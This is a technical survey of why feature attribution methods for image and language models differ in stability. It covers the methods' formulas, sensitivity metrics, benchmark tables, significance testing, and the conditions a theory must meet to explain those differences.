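# Why some attribution methods are stable and others are not: the theoretical explanations

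## Attribution methods and the meanings of stability

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of a machine learning model. Given a model and an input, an attribution method returns a score for each feature of the input, such as a pixel or a table column. The score represents how much the feature contributed to the model's output, and the scores together form an attribution map. Developers use these maps to debug models, and users consult them when deciding whether to trust a prediction.

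An attribution map is hard to rely on if it changes when almost nothing else has. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) argued that an explanation of a model's behaviour around an input should stay roughly constant for very similar inputs. Some attribution methods come much closer to this than others. Any explanation of the difference depends on what "stable" means, and the literature uses the word for several properties, some of which a method can have without the others.

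### One image and one table row

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives the example of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. It classifies a 224 by 224 pixel photograph as a goldfish with a probability of 98.72%. If the features are square patches 28 pixels wide, there are 64 of them, and the attribution map is a list of 64 numbers, which software usually draws as a coloured overlay. Keeping only the top-scoring quarter of the features and blanking the rest still gives "goldfish", with a probability of 95.86%.

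Attribution works the same way for tabular data. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area, number of rooms, garden size and age. For one house, the map might be (10, 3, 2, 1), in thousands of pounds. Floor area then accounts for £10,000 of the £16,000 by which the predicted price exceeds that of a reference house.

### The methods and their formulas

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, uses a single notation for the common methods. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for one class at an input $x$ with features $x_1,\dots,x_d$, and let $\phi_i$ be the attribution score of feature $i$. Some methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for absent features, such as an all-black image.

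The simplest map is the gradient:

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each score is the rate at which the output rises as that feature alone increases. Many implementations then take the absolute value. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value, which estimates the feature's contribution by extending the slope all the way down to zero:

$$\phi_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

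Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance that the feature travels:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the input with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_n$ added:

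$$\phi_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

As the number of copies grows, this signed average converges to the gradient of a noise-smoothed version of the model. Some implementations average absolute values instead, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed model.

Another group of methods works from quantities inside the network. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps $A^k$ of a late layer, which are coarse grids of activations:

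$$\phi=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It weights each grid by the average gradient over its $Z$ positions, adds the grids up, and keeps the positive part (ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backward, layer by layer. Each unit $j$ splits its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what each of them fed into it:

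$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j,\qquad z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Attention rollout applies to transformers, whose attention matrices $A_\ell$ record how strongly each patch draws on every other patch in layer $\ell$:

$$R_\ell=\tfrac12(A_\ell+I)\,R_{\ell-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

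The product tracks how attention mixes the patches from the first layer to the last. The map is the row of the final matrix for the token that the classifier uses to make its prediction.

The removal-based methods need no access to the network's interior. Occlusion replaces one patch $p$ of features with a reference value and records the drop in the output:

$$\phi_p=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }p)$$

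LIME removes many random subsets of features and fits a simple, usually linear, model $g$ to the outputs:

$$\min_g\ \sum_z\pi_x(z)\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

In this formula $z$ marks which features remain, $x_z$ is the altered input, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to inputs close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution scores. SHAP takes its rule from the Shapley value of cooperative game theory:

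$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of $s$ features that does not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The score is feature $i$'s average effect when the features arrive in random order. The sum runs over every subset, so software usually estimates it from a sample, and one popular estimator, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression with a special set of weights and no penalty. RISE averages $N$ random masks $m^{(n)}$, weighting each by the model's output on the masked input:

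$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f\big(x\odot m^{(n)}\big)\,m_i^{(n)}$$

Each mask keeps a feature with probability $p$, and $\odot$ is feature-by-feature multiplication. A feature scores highly if the output tends to be high when that feature is kept.

Attribution methods can give different results even for a model that just multiplies two inputs, $f=x_1x_2$. At the point (3, 4), with zero as the baseline, the gradient is (4, 3), since each input's slope is the other input's value. Gradient times input gives (12, 12), and so does occlusion, because setting either input to zero reduces the product from 12 to 0. Integrated gradients and SHAP both give (6, 6). SHAP gets this by averaging over the order in which the inputs are added, since an input contributes 0 if it is added first and 12 if it is added second. Researchers call such differences between methods disagreement, as distinct from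 instability, in which the attributions from a single method change.

### What changes: the input, the model or the settings

The most common test changes the input and holds the model fixed. The change can be random noise or the result of a search for the worst possible change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for a small alteration to a photograph of a bull mastiff and found one that moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but changed the gradient map markedly. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, distinguish this failure from the opposite one, in which the map is misleading because it stays almost the same when a small change to the input flips the prediction.

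Model perturbation holds the input fixed and changes the network by retraining it, compressing it or replacing some of its weights. How much the map should change depends on how much the model changed. Two training runs that produce nearly the same classifier should presumably yield similar maps. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) changed the model more drastically by giving the final layer of an image classifier random weights. If the map stays the same after such a change, that is evidence against the method.

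The third possibility is to change the method's own settings, such as its baseline, noise level, number of samples or random seed. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to the same product model at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline the map is (1/2, 1/2), and with (1, 0) it is (0, 1). Both maps are valid because each divides up the difference in output from its own baseline, but a reader has to know the baseline to interpret the map.

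### How far the map moves

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure input stability with a local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in the map to the change in the input:

$$L(x)=\max_{0<\|y-x\|\le r}\frac{\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|}{\|y-x\|}$$

The maximum runs over altered inputs $y$ within a radius $r$ of $x$. They chose a local constant over a global one because nobody expects two very different inputs to have similar explanations. For categorical columns, where a tiny change makes no sense, they take the maximum over nearby rows of the dataset instead. (Measures of relative stability, by contrast, compare the map's change with changes in the model's own behaviour.)

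Yeh and colleagues proposed max-sensitivity, which drops the division:

$$S(x)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

Therefore, $S(x)\le r\,L(x)$. A map with a local Lipschitz constant of 5 can change by at most 0.5 within a radius of 0.1.

Nobody computes either maximum exactly for a large network. Researchers try some altered inputs and report the largest value they find, so the published number is a lower bound that depends on how thoroughly they searched. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues sampled three altered copies of each image in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran an optimiser for up to 200 evaluations on most methods, but only 40 on LIME and SHAP, which are slow to compute. The shorter search probably makes those two look more stable by comparison.

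Both measures describe the worst case. Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean, which makes it more informative about ordinary noise and less informative about an adversary. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends reporting the maximum as well, because one large deviation can matter in a high-stakes setting even when the average looks fine. Switching between the maximum and the average can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In the vision-transformer results of *Playing the network backward* (2026), the method DAVE has a lower maximum sensitivity than TIBAV (0.781 against 1.062) but a higher average (0.643 against 0.512).

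Huang and colleagues also measure the probability that a randomly altered input within the radius leaves the prediction unchanged but changes the map by more than some threshold. A method's worst case may be terrible but almost never arise from random noise. Such events are rare enough that plain sampling tends to miss them, so Huang and colleagues estimate the probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities, each of which is easy to measure.

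### How to compare two maps

All of these measures need a distance between maps, and the choice of distance can decide the verdict. Apart from the ordinary Euclidean distance, three are common. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that two maps have in common. Rank correlation (Spearman's version) compares only the order of the scores:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i\delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

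where $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two maps. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Cosine distance compares the directions of two maps $a$ and $b$ and ignores their lengths:

$$1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

In this example, correcting the house's floor area by one square metre changes its map from (10, 3, 2, 1) to (10, 1, 2, 3). The first row of the table compares these two maps. The other rows compare the original map with a doubled copy and with a copy whose signs are flipped.

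| Second map | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 2, 3) | 2.83 | 0.035 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| (20, 6, 4, 2) | 10.68 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−10, −3, −2, −1) | 21.35 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The corrected map is almost identical to the original by cosine distance, because floor area dominates both. The two are nearly unrelated by rank correlation, because rooms and age have swapped places. Pearson correlation, which uses the scores rather than their order, is 0.92. Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that counts anything above 0.6 as consistent and anything below 0.4 as inconsistent. Whether the map is stable depends on what its reader needs, since the correction changes the second most important feature but not the main driver of the price.

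The doubled map shows why raw distances are hard to compare across methods. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that each method may produce scores on its own scale, and doubling a method's scores doubles its max-sensitivity and its Lipschitz constant. Researchers therefore often normalise first. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. For the house, this gives a distance of 0.31 for the corrected map and zero for the other two, so a complete reversal of sign goes undetected.

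Yeh and colleagues' random-weights test gives a real example of the same effect. The rank correlation between gradient maps before and after randomising the final layer was 0.17 with signs kept and 0.57 with absolute values. The first figure indicates that the gradient map clearly responds to the model, but the second indicates that much of the map survives the randomisation. A max-sensitivity or correlation value is therefore hard to interpret unless its normalisation is also stated.

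### Continuity and Lipschitz stability

A map is continuous at an input if its scores approach their values at that input as other inputs get closer to it. Lipschitz stability also requires that the scores change by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. Every Lipschitz map is continuous, but some continuous maps are not Lipschitz. For example, the one-feature model $f(x)=\tfrac23x^{3/2}$ has the gradient $\sqrt{x}$, which is continuous. Moving from 0 to 0.0001 changes the score by 0.01, which is 100 times the distance, and moving from 0 to 0.00000001 changes it by 10,000 times the distance. This ratio has no upper limit, so the gradient is not Lipschitz.

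Many networks use ReLU units, which make the gradient discontinuous. The gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 0 below zero and 1 above it. For two inputs 0.001 to either side of zero, the change in gradient divided by the distance between the inputs is 500. At a millionth to either side, it is 500,000. Max-sensitivity never exceeds 1 here, however small the gap. Yeh and colleagues prefer it partly because it stays finite whenever the scores are bounded, even where the Lipschitz constant does not.

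*What Makes a Good Explanation?* observes that low max-sensitivity does not imply continuity either. A map that rises in steps of 0.001 is discontinuous at each step, but the jumps are too small for a reader to notice. Conversely, a continuous map can change a lot when the input changes slightly. The gradient of $f(x)=500x^2$ is $1000x$, which is Lipschitz with a constant of 1,000, so a change of 0.01 in the input changes the attribution score by 10. Proving that a method is continuous, or Lipschitz with an unstated constant, therefore does not show whether it is stable in practice.

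### A guarantee about the prediction

Xue and colleagues use "stable" in another sense. They study binary attributions, which mark each feature as explanatory or not, for instance by selecting the top-scoring quarter. They call a selection consistent if the model makes its original prediction from the selected features alone. A consistent selection is stable if revealing any further features does not change that prediction.

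The goldfish selection is consistent but fails the second test. Adding a single patch to the visible quarter changes the prediction to axolotl, a kind of salamander, at 55.14%, with goldfish down to 30.24%. Verifying full stability by brute force is infeasible because, with 16 of 64 patches selected, there are $2^{48}$ ways to reveal more, about 280 trillion. Xue and colleagues therefore work with two weaker properties. A selection is incrementally stable with radius $r$ if revealing up to $r$ more features cannot change the prediction. It is decrementally stable with radius $r$ if removing up to $r$ unselected features from the full input cannot change the prediction.

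To guarantee these properties they alter the classifier. Their smoothed version averages the original's outputs over copies of the input in which each feature survives with probability $\lambda$. Revealing one more feature can only matter in the copies that keep it, so it moves any class probability by at most $\lambda$. The leading class loses at most $\lambda$ and the runner-up gains at most $\lambda$, which means the lead shrinks by no more than $2\lambda$ per feature. If the leading class has probability $p_A$ on the selected features and the runner-up has $p_B$, the prediction is safe up to a radius of

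$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

With a lead of 0.9 and $\lambda=1/4$, the radius is 1.8, enough for one extra feature. Lowering $\lambda$ to $1/8$ raises the radius to 3.6, enough for three. A lead cannot exceed 1, so when $\lambda$ is above one half the radius is below 1 and guarantees nothing. The same formula gives the decremental radius when the lead is computed from the full input. However, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, which has to work from heavily blanked inputs, and does not extend to the original classifier.

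A Lipschitz constant appears in this argument too, but it limits how much the model's output responds to revealing features, not how much the selection responds to a change in the input. Suppose an image contains two separate regions, each enough to secure the prediction regardless of what else is visible. A method that jumps from one region to the other under slight noise always passes the test of Xue and colleagues, even though its map changes completely. Conversely, a method that always selects the top-left patch has a max-sensitivity of zero, but revealing the rest of the image will usually overturn the model's prediction from that patch.

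## The stability differences that tests have found

### Early tests

Researchers began to measure the stability of attribution maps in 2017 and 2018. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven methods: LIME, SHAP, occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the ε-rule of LRP. They first tested LIME and SHAP on artificial data with two features. For a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight line, both methods gave nearly the same scores to neighbouring points. For a two-layer neural network, the scores varied a lot within small neighbourhoods, so a method's stability depends partly on the model it explains.

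They then searched for the worst perturbation within a radius of 0.1. They trained random forests on standard tabular datasets and tested LIME and SHAP again. In the Boston housing data, the search found altered rows that were extremely close to the originals but had considerably different explanations. But a random forest's prediction changes in steps, so some of these differences may come from the model rather than the attribution method.

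Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested all seven methods on 100 test images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a convolutional network. Small perturbations changed every method's map considerably, and LIME's most of all. They blame this on LIME's sparse maps, which score whole superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) rather than single pixels. They concluded that removal-based methods are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. LIME's shorter search should have made it look more stable, so it does not explain why LIME came last. A bigger concern is that differences in scale between the maps may have affected the comparison, because they do not report normalising the maps.

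Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, avoided the scale problem by making the absolute scores in each map add up to 1. They tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that passes back differences from a reference input. They used SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, and 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet. For each photograph, they looked for an altered copy that kept the predicted label but changed the map as much as possible. One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass. Both ran for 300 small steps.

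As a comparison, Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel at random by the same amount. With a change of 8 per pixel, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the original and altered maps shared on average less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 image would share about 2%, so the maps had not become random. The researchers note that the maps' overall shape mostly survived the noise. The attacks were far more effective than random noise of the same size. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, both on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images for which they trained their own convolutional network.

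### Thirteen methods on eight vision models

The broadest comparison is the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. They ran 13 attribution methods on 1,000 validation images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, and always explained the class that the model predicted. Four of the methods are new here:

- VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the input, where SmoothGrad takes the mean.
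- GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and a baseline.
- Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM with weights that also use second and third derivatives.
- AttnLRP extends LRP with rules for attention layers.

The eight pretrained models, or backbones, differ mainly in how they combine information across the image. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so each layer combines neighbouring positions. In ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer, every patch can attend to every other. Swin-B restricts attention to local windows, PVT-v2 computes it over a shrunken copy of the image, and MaxViT-S combines local blocks with a sparse grid that spans the whole image. MobileViT mixes convolution with attention. The two sizes of EfficientViT use linear attention, which also connects all positions but requires less computation.

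The table gives the mean max-sensitivity over the 1,000 images; lower values mean more stable attributions. The last column gives each method's average rank over the eight backbones, calculated from the published scores. Attention rollout and AttnLRP have no rank because Nishankar and colleagues could apply them only to ViT-B/16.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S | MobileViT | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 | Mean rank |
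|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 2.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 2.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 4.38 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.74 | 0.23 | 1.17 | 1.68 | 5.50 |
| Gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 5.63 |
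| Occlusion | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 6.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 6.88 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.41 | 73.49 | 0.86 | 3.07 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 6.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0.91 | 3.29 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 7.50 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.96 | 1.42 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 8.25 |
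| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 3.18 | 1.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 9.88 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.09 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.93 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

LIME ranks last on five of the eight backbones, which agrees with the 2018 test. But RISE and occlusion are also removal-based, and RISE never ranks below fourth while occlusion ranks in the middle, so the benchmark contradicts the broader claim that removal-based methods are the unstable ones. Attention rollout has the lowest score on ViT-B/16, though its maps are nearly flat.

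SmoothGrad scores lower than the plain gradient on all eight backbones, by a factor of 1.9 to 3.9. Integrated gradients also averages gradients, but it is more stable than the plain gradient only on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, and less stable on the other six. This may be partly because it multiplies the averaged gradients by the input's distance from the baseline. Multiplying the plain gradient by the input makes it 12% to 22% less stable on all eight backbones. Integrated gradients is more stable than gradient times input on six of the eight backbones, mostly by a small margin.

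This result is less favorable to integrated gradients than Ghorbani and colleagues' result, but the tests differed. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for damaging perturbations on two convolutional networks, while the benchmark used random perturbations on eight models. A method could be more stable than the gradient under perturbations chosen to do damage without being more stable under random ones.

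The two CAM methods depend most on the backbone. Grad-CAM++ has the best score in the table on ResNet-50, at 0.19, and the worst on ViT-B/16, at 17.18. Grad-CAM scores nearly the same as Grad-CAM++ on Swin-B and PVT-v2 but is far more stable on ViT-B/16, at 1.94. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this gap to a division in Grad-CAM++ whose denominator can pass through zero.

### Which gaps are statistically significant

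Nishankar and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether the rankings could be due to chance. The test ranks the eleven methods with complete results from 1 to 11 on each backbone. If the methods were equally stable, every mean rank should be close to 6. The observed ranks give a test statistic of 36.8 and a p-value of 0.00006 (0.0003 after correcting for testing five metrics), so at least some methods differ in stability.

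To find out which ones differ, they applied the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly, at the 5% level, if their mean ranks are further apart than a critical difference:

$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here $k=11$ is the number of methods, $N=8$ is the number of backbones, and $q$ is a constant from a statistical table, about 3.22 for eleven methods. The resulting threshold is 5.34, almost half the length of the ranking. Nishankar and colleagues report that only GradientSHAP and LIME are significantly less stable than RISE. SmoothGrad also differs from both GradientSHAP and LIME by more than the threshold, and Grad-CAM differs from LIME by slightly more than the threshold (5.50).

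The mean ranks of SmoothGrad and the plain gradient are only 3.0 apart, which is not significant in the Nemenyi test and would take about 26 backbones to become so. But the test is stricter than this comparison needs, because it guards against false alarms among all 55 pairs of methods. SmoothGrad was designed to steady the gradient, so there was a reason to compare these two before seeing any results. SmoothGrad came out ahead on all eight backbones, which would have a probability of 1 in 256 if each method were equally likely to win on any given backbone. That figure overstates the evidence because it treats the backbones as independent, when they were all given the same images and two of them share a design. Still, eight wins with gaps this large are good evidence that SmoothGrad is more stable.

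### Noise, outliers and software

Every score in the table comes from one random seed and three perturbations per image. Quantus, the open-source library that computed the scores, uses 200 perturbations by default. If the sensitivities followed a normal distribution, the largest of three would on average lie about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.75 for the largest of 200. Despite the metric's name, the benchmark is therefore closer to a test of ordinary noise than of the worst case.

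A few extreme images also distort some of the means. Nishankar and colleagues reran the two CAM methods on 100 images and recorded each image's result. They used the same three perturbations per image but a simpler implementation of their own. In this table, a map is undefined if it has the same score everywhere.

| Backbone | Grad-CAM, median | Grad-CAM++, median | Grad-CAM++, mean | Grad-CAM++, largest | Undefined Grad-CAM++ maps |
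|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 18.1 | 523 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 11.5 | 78 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 276 | 23,000 | 16 |

Grad-CAM++ appears about 90 times less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 when judged by the means, and about 11 times less stable when judged by the medians, which better reflect a typical image. Even the smaller difference is large, and plain Grad-CAM shows no comparable one. On EfficientViT-B1, a single image accounts for almost all of the mean of 276, and the median for Grad-CAM++ is slightly lower than for Grad-CAM. VarGrad's score of 73.49 on Swin-B may have a similar cause. Nishankar and colleagues say that a few images dominate it, but they give no median, so it is unclear how unstable VarGrad is on a typical image.

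Grad-CAM's mean on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main table and 0.27 in the rerun, a sevenfold difference that Nishankar and colleagues attribute to the choice of implementation and network layer. This difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods, so a single cell of the table is weak evidence.

### The denominator of the metric

Yeh and colleagues defined max-sensitivity as a distance between two maps, but Quantus divides that distance by a second quantity. Its documentation specifies the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squares, for both the numerator and the denominator, but does not state whether the denominator is the size of the original map or of the input image. The choice matters because only dividing by the size of the map cancels the scale of a method's scores.

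If every map ran from 0 to 1, as Nishankar and colleagues report, some of the published results are too large for either of two possible denominators, the size of the original map or the size of the image. Two maps of 224 by 224 pixels could differ by at most 224, the square root of the number of pixels. The size of the original map would be at least 1, because its highest value is 1, so dividing by it could not give a result above 224. The rerun contains values of 523 and 23,000. The size of a standardised colour image would be roughly 388, so dividing by it could not give a result above about 0.6. Most of the scores in the main table are higher than that.

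Neither denominator fits the results if all the maps ran from 0 to 1, so some of them probably reached the metric without rescaling. The documentation is inconsistent on this point, listing rescaling as off by default in the function's signature and on by default in the description below it. Dividing unscaled maps by their own size would explain the extreme values, because a map that is almost zero everywhere makes the denominator tiny. The scale would also cancel, so the comparison between methods would be fair. If the maps were divided by the size of the image instead, methods with small scores would look too stable. Division by the size of the image seems less likely, because the methods' raw scores differ widely in scale, yet most of the results are close to 1.

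Max-sensitivity values from different libraries are not directly comparable because the libraries calculate them differently. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, draws ten perturbations by default and changes each input value by at most 0.02. The benchmarking library attribench divides each map by its largest absolute score.

### Language models

There is much less evidence on language models. A prompt has no direct equivalent of faint pixel noise, so researchers reword, repeat or reorder parts of it instead. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, did this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They split each prompt into units, such as an instruction, a retrieved passage or the question, and gave each unit an attribution score. They compared the resulting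 maps only when the model's output stayed the same.

They tested attention scores, a removal-based method that deletes one unit at a time, and a new method called RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), which shares only its name with the image method. RISE scores a unit by how much information about the output it adds to the rest of the prompt. Two identical instructions should therefore both score zero, since each makes the other redundant.

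According to the abstract, RISE is significantly more stable than removal-based methods, but the main results show the opposite. The rank correlation between the maps of the original and altered prompts was 0.81 for the removal-based method, 0.68 for attention and 0.31 for RISE. Sengupta and colleagues argue that RISE should change its ranking when redundant text appears, and that the removal-based method is stable for a bad reason. Deleting the question ruins the answer regardless of what the other units contain, so the question always ranks first. In their example prompt, the removal-based method gave the question 0.92 of the total score and most of the other units zero.

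That argument is reasonable, but the data are too inconsistent to support a ranking of the methods. In an appendix, the correlations for RISE are 0.74 for duplication, 0.69 for paraphrasing and 0.72 for reordering, which cannot average to 0.31. In a separate test with 30 examples, RISE and the removal-based method have identical means and standard deviations on both measures (3.79 ± 5.48 on one), which suggests that they produced the same scores. Here too, the ranking depends on the choice of distance. By overlap of the top five units, attention is the most stable of the three methods, at 0.88 against 0.83 for the removal-based method.

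### The differences that need explaining

Five differences, all from image models, are secure enough to need an explanation, provided that the benchmark's scores are comparable across methods:

1. LIME is one of the least stable methods under small input perturbations, in both the 2018 and the 2026 tests.
2. RISE is among the most stable, although it is removal-based like LIME.
3. SmoothGrad is more stable than the plain gradient on all eight backbones.
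4. Integrated gradients has no consistent advantage over the plain gradient under random noise, although it was the hardest of three methods to attack.
5. Grad-CAM++ is about as stable as Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but much less stable on ViT-B/16, even for a typical image.

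## What a theory must show to explain a difference in stability

Researchers have proposed causes for most of these five differences. SmoothGrad may be more stable than the gradient because it averages over a region, and Grad-CAM++ may be unstable because it divides by a number close to zero. The usual theoretical support is a theorem that bounds how much one method's map can change. Such a theorem can be correct without explaining why another method's map changes more. To explain the difference, a theory has to meet six requirements.

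### 1. Fix the perturbation, the distance and the scale

The claim that one method is more stable than another has no definite meaning until these three are fixed. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes one definition that requires similar maps for all similar inputs and another that covers only small changes to unimportant features, so a method could satisfy the second and fail the first.

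The choice of distance can reverse a result. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) fine-tuned three convolutional networks on chest X-rays and compared each network's maps from before and after fine-tuning. They used Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, a related method that weights each position in the feature grid by its own gradient. In the table, overlap is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights, and correlation is Pearson's.

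| Method | Network | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

For both methods, the two measures rank the networks in exactly opposite orders. If a theory predicted especially stable LayerCAM maps for InceptionV3, the overlap results would support it but the correlation results would contradict it.

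Scale matters just as much. Suppose a theorem compares the Lipschitz constants of the gradient and of gradient times input, for images with pixel values from 0 to 255. Rescaling the pixels to run from 0 to 1 multiplies the gradient's constant by 255² but the other constant by only 255. The model and its predictions are unchanged, but the ratio between the constants has changed by a factor of 255, which could easily reverse their ranking.

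### 2. Separate the method's share of the instability from the model's

The gradient of $f(x)=500x^2$ changes a lot because the model's slope really does change that fast. A theory about methods has to set aside this part of the instability, which comes from the model rather than the method.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) that the common tests reveal weaknesses in the network rather than in the attribution method. They added uniform noise to an image, making copies that still looked like the original to a person. The network misclassified about half of the copies with noise of up to 0.05, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06.

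They therefore call two inputs similar only if the inputs are close and the logit of the predicted class (its raw score before conversion to a probability) differs by at most δ. Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the maps of such inputs. To generate the inputs, they train a separate generative adversarial network for each image, on about 1,500 copies of it.

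Kiourti and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained one network well and another badly. On CIFAR-10, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. A conventional sensitivity metric ranked the methods differently on the two networks, with integrated gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the bad one. Another metric, OSR, ranked the methods in the same order on both networks. Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that OSR measures the method alone.

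One reason to doubt this is that OSR uses the raw distance between maps, so a method with large scores could look unstable on every network, which would also produce a consistent ranking. Scale is probably not the only influence, because the conventional metric uses raw distances too and its rankings did change, but a comparison with normalised maps would be more convincing. The similarity condition is also loose. In the generated images shown, δ is 5, which is enough to lower a probability from 99.9% to 87% if the other logits stay the same. The training loss, as printed, penalises logit drops smaller than δ but not larger ones, which is the opposite of what the definition requires.

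Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, keep the ordinary perturbations and divide by the change in the model's behaviour instead. Their relative stability metrics have the form

$$\max_y\ \frac{\big\|(\phi(y)-\phi(x))/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(D(x,y),\,\varepsilon\big)}$$

The numerator is the percentage change in each feature's score, and the maximum is taken over altered inputs $y$ with the same predicted class. $D$ is the percentage change in the input for relative input stability, the percentage change in a hidden layer's activations for relative representation stability, and the change in the logits for relative output stability. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Higher values mean less stable maps.

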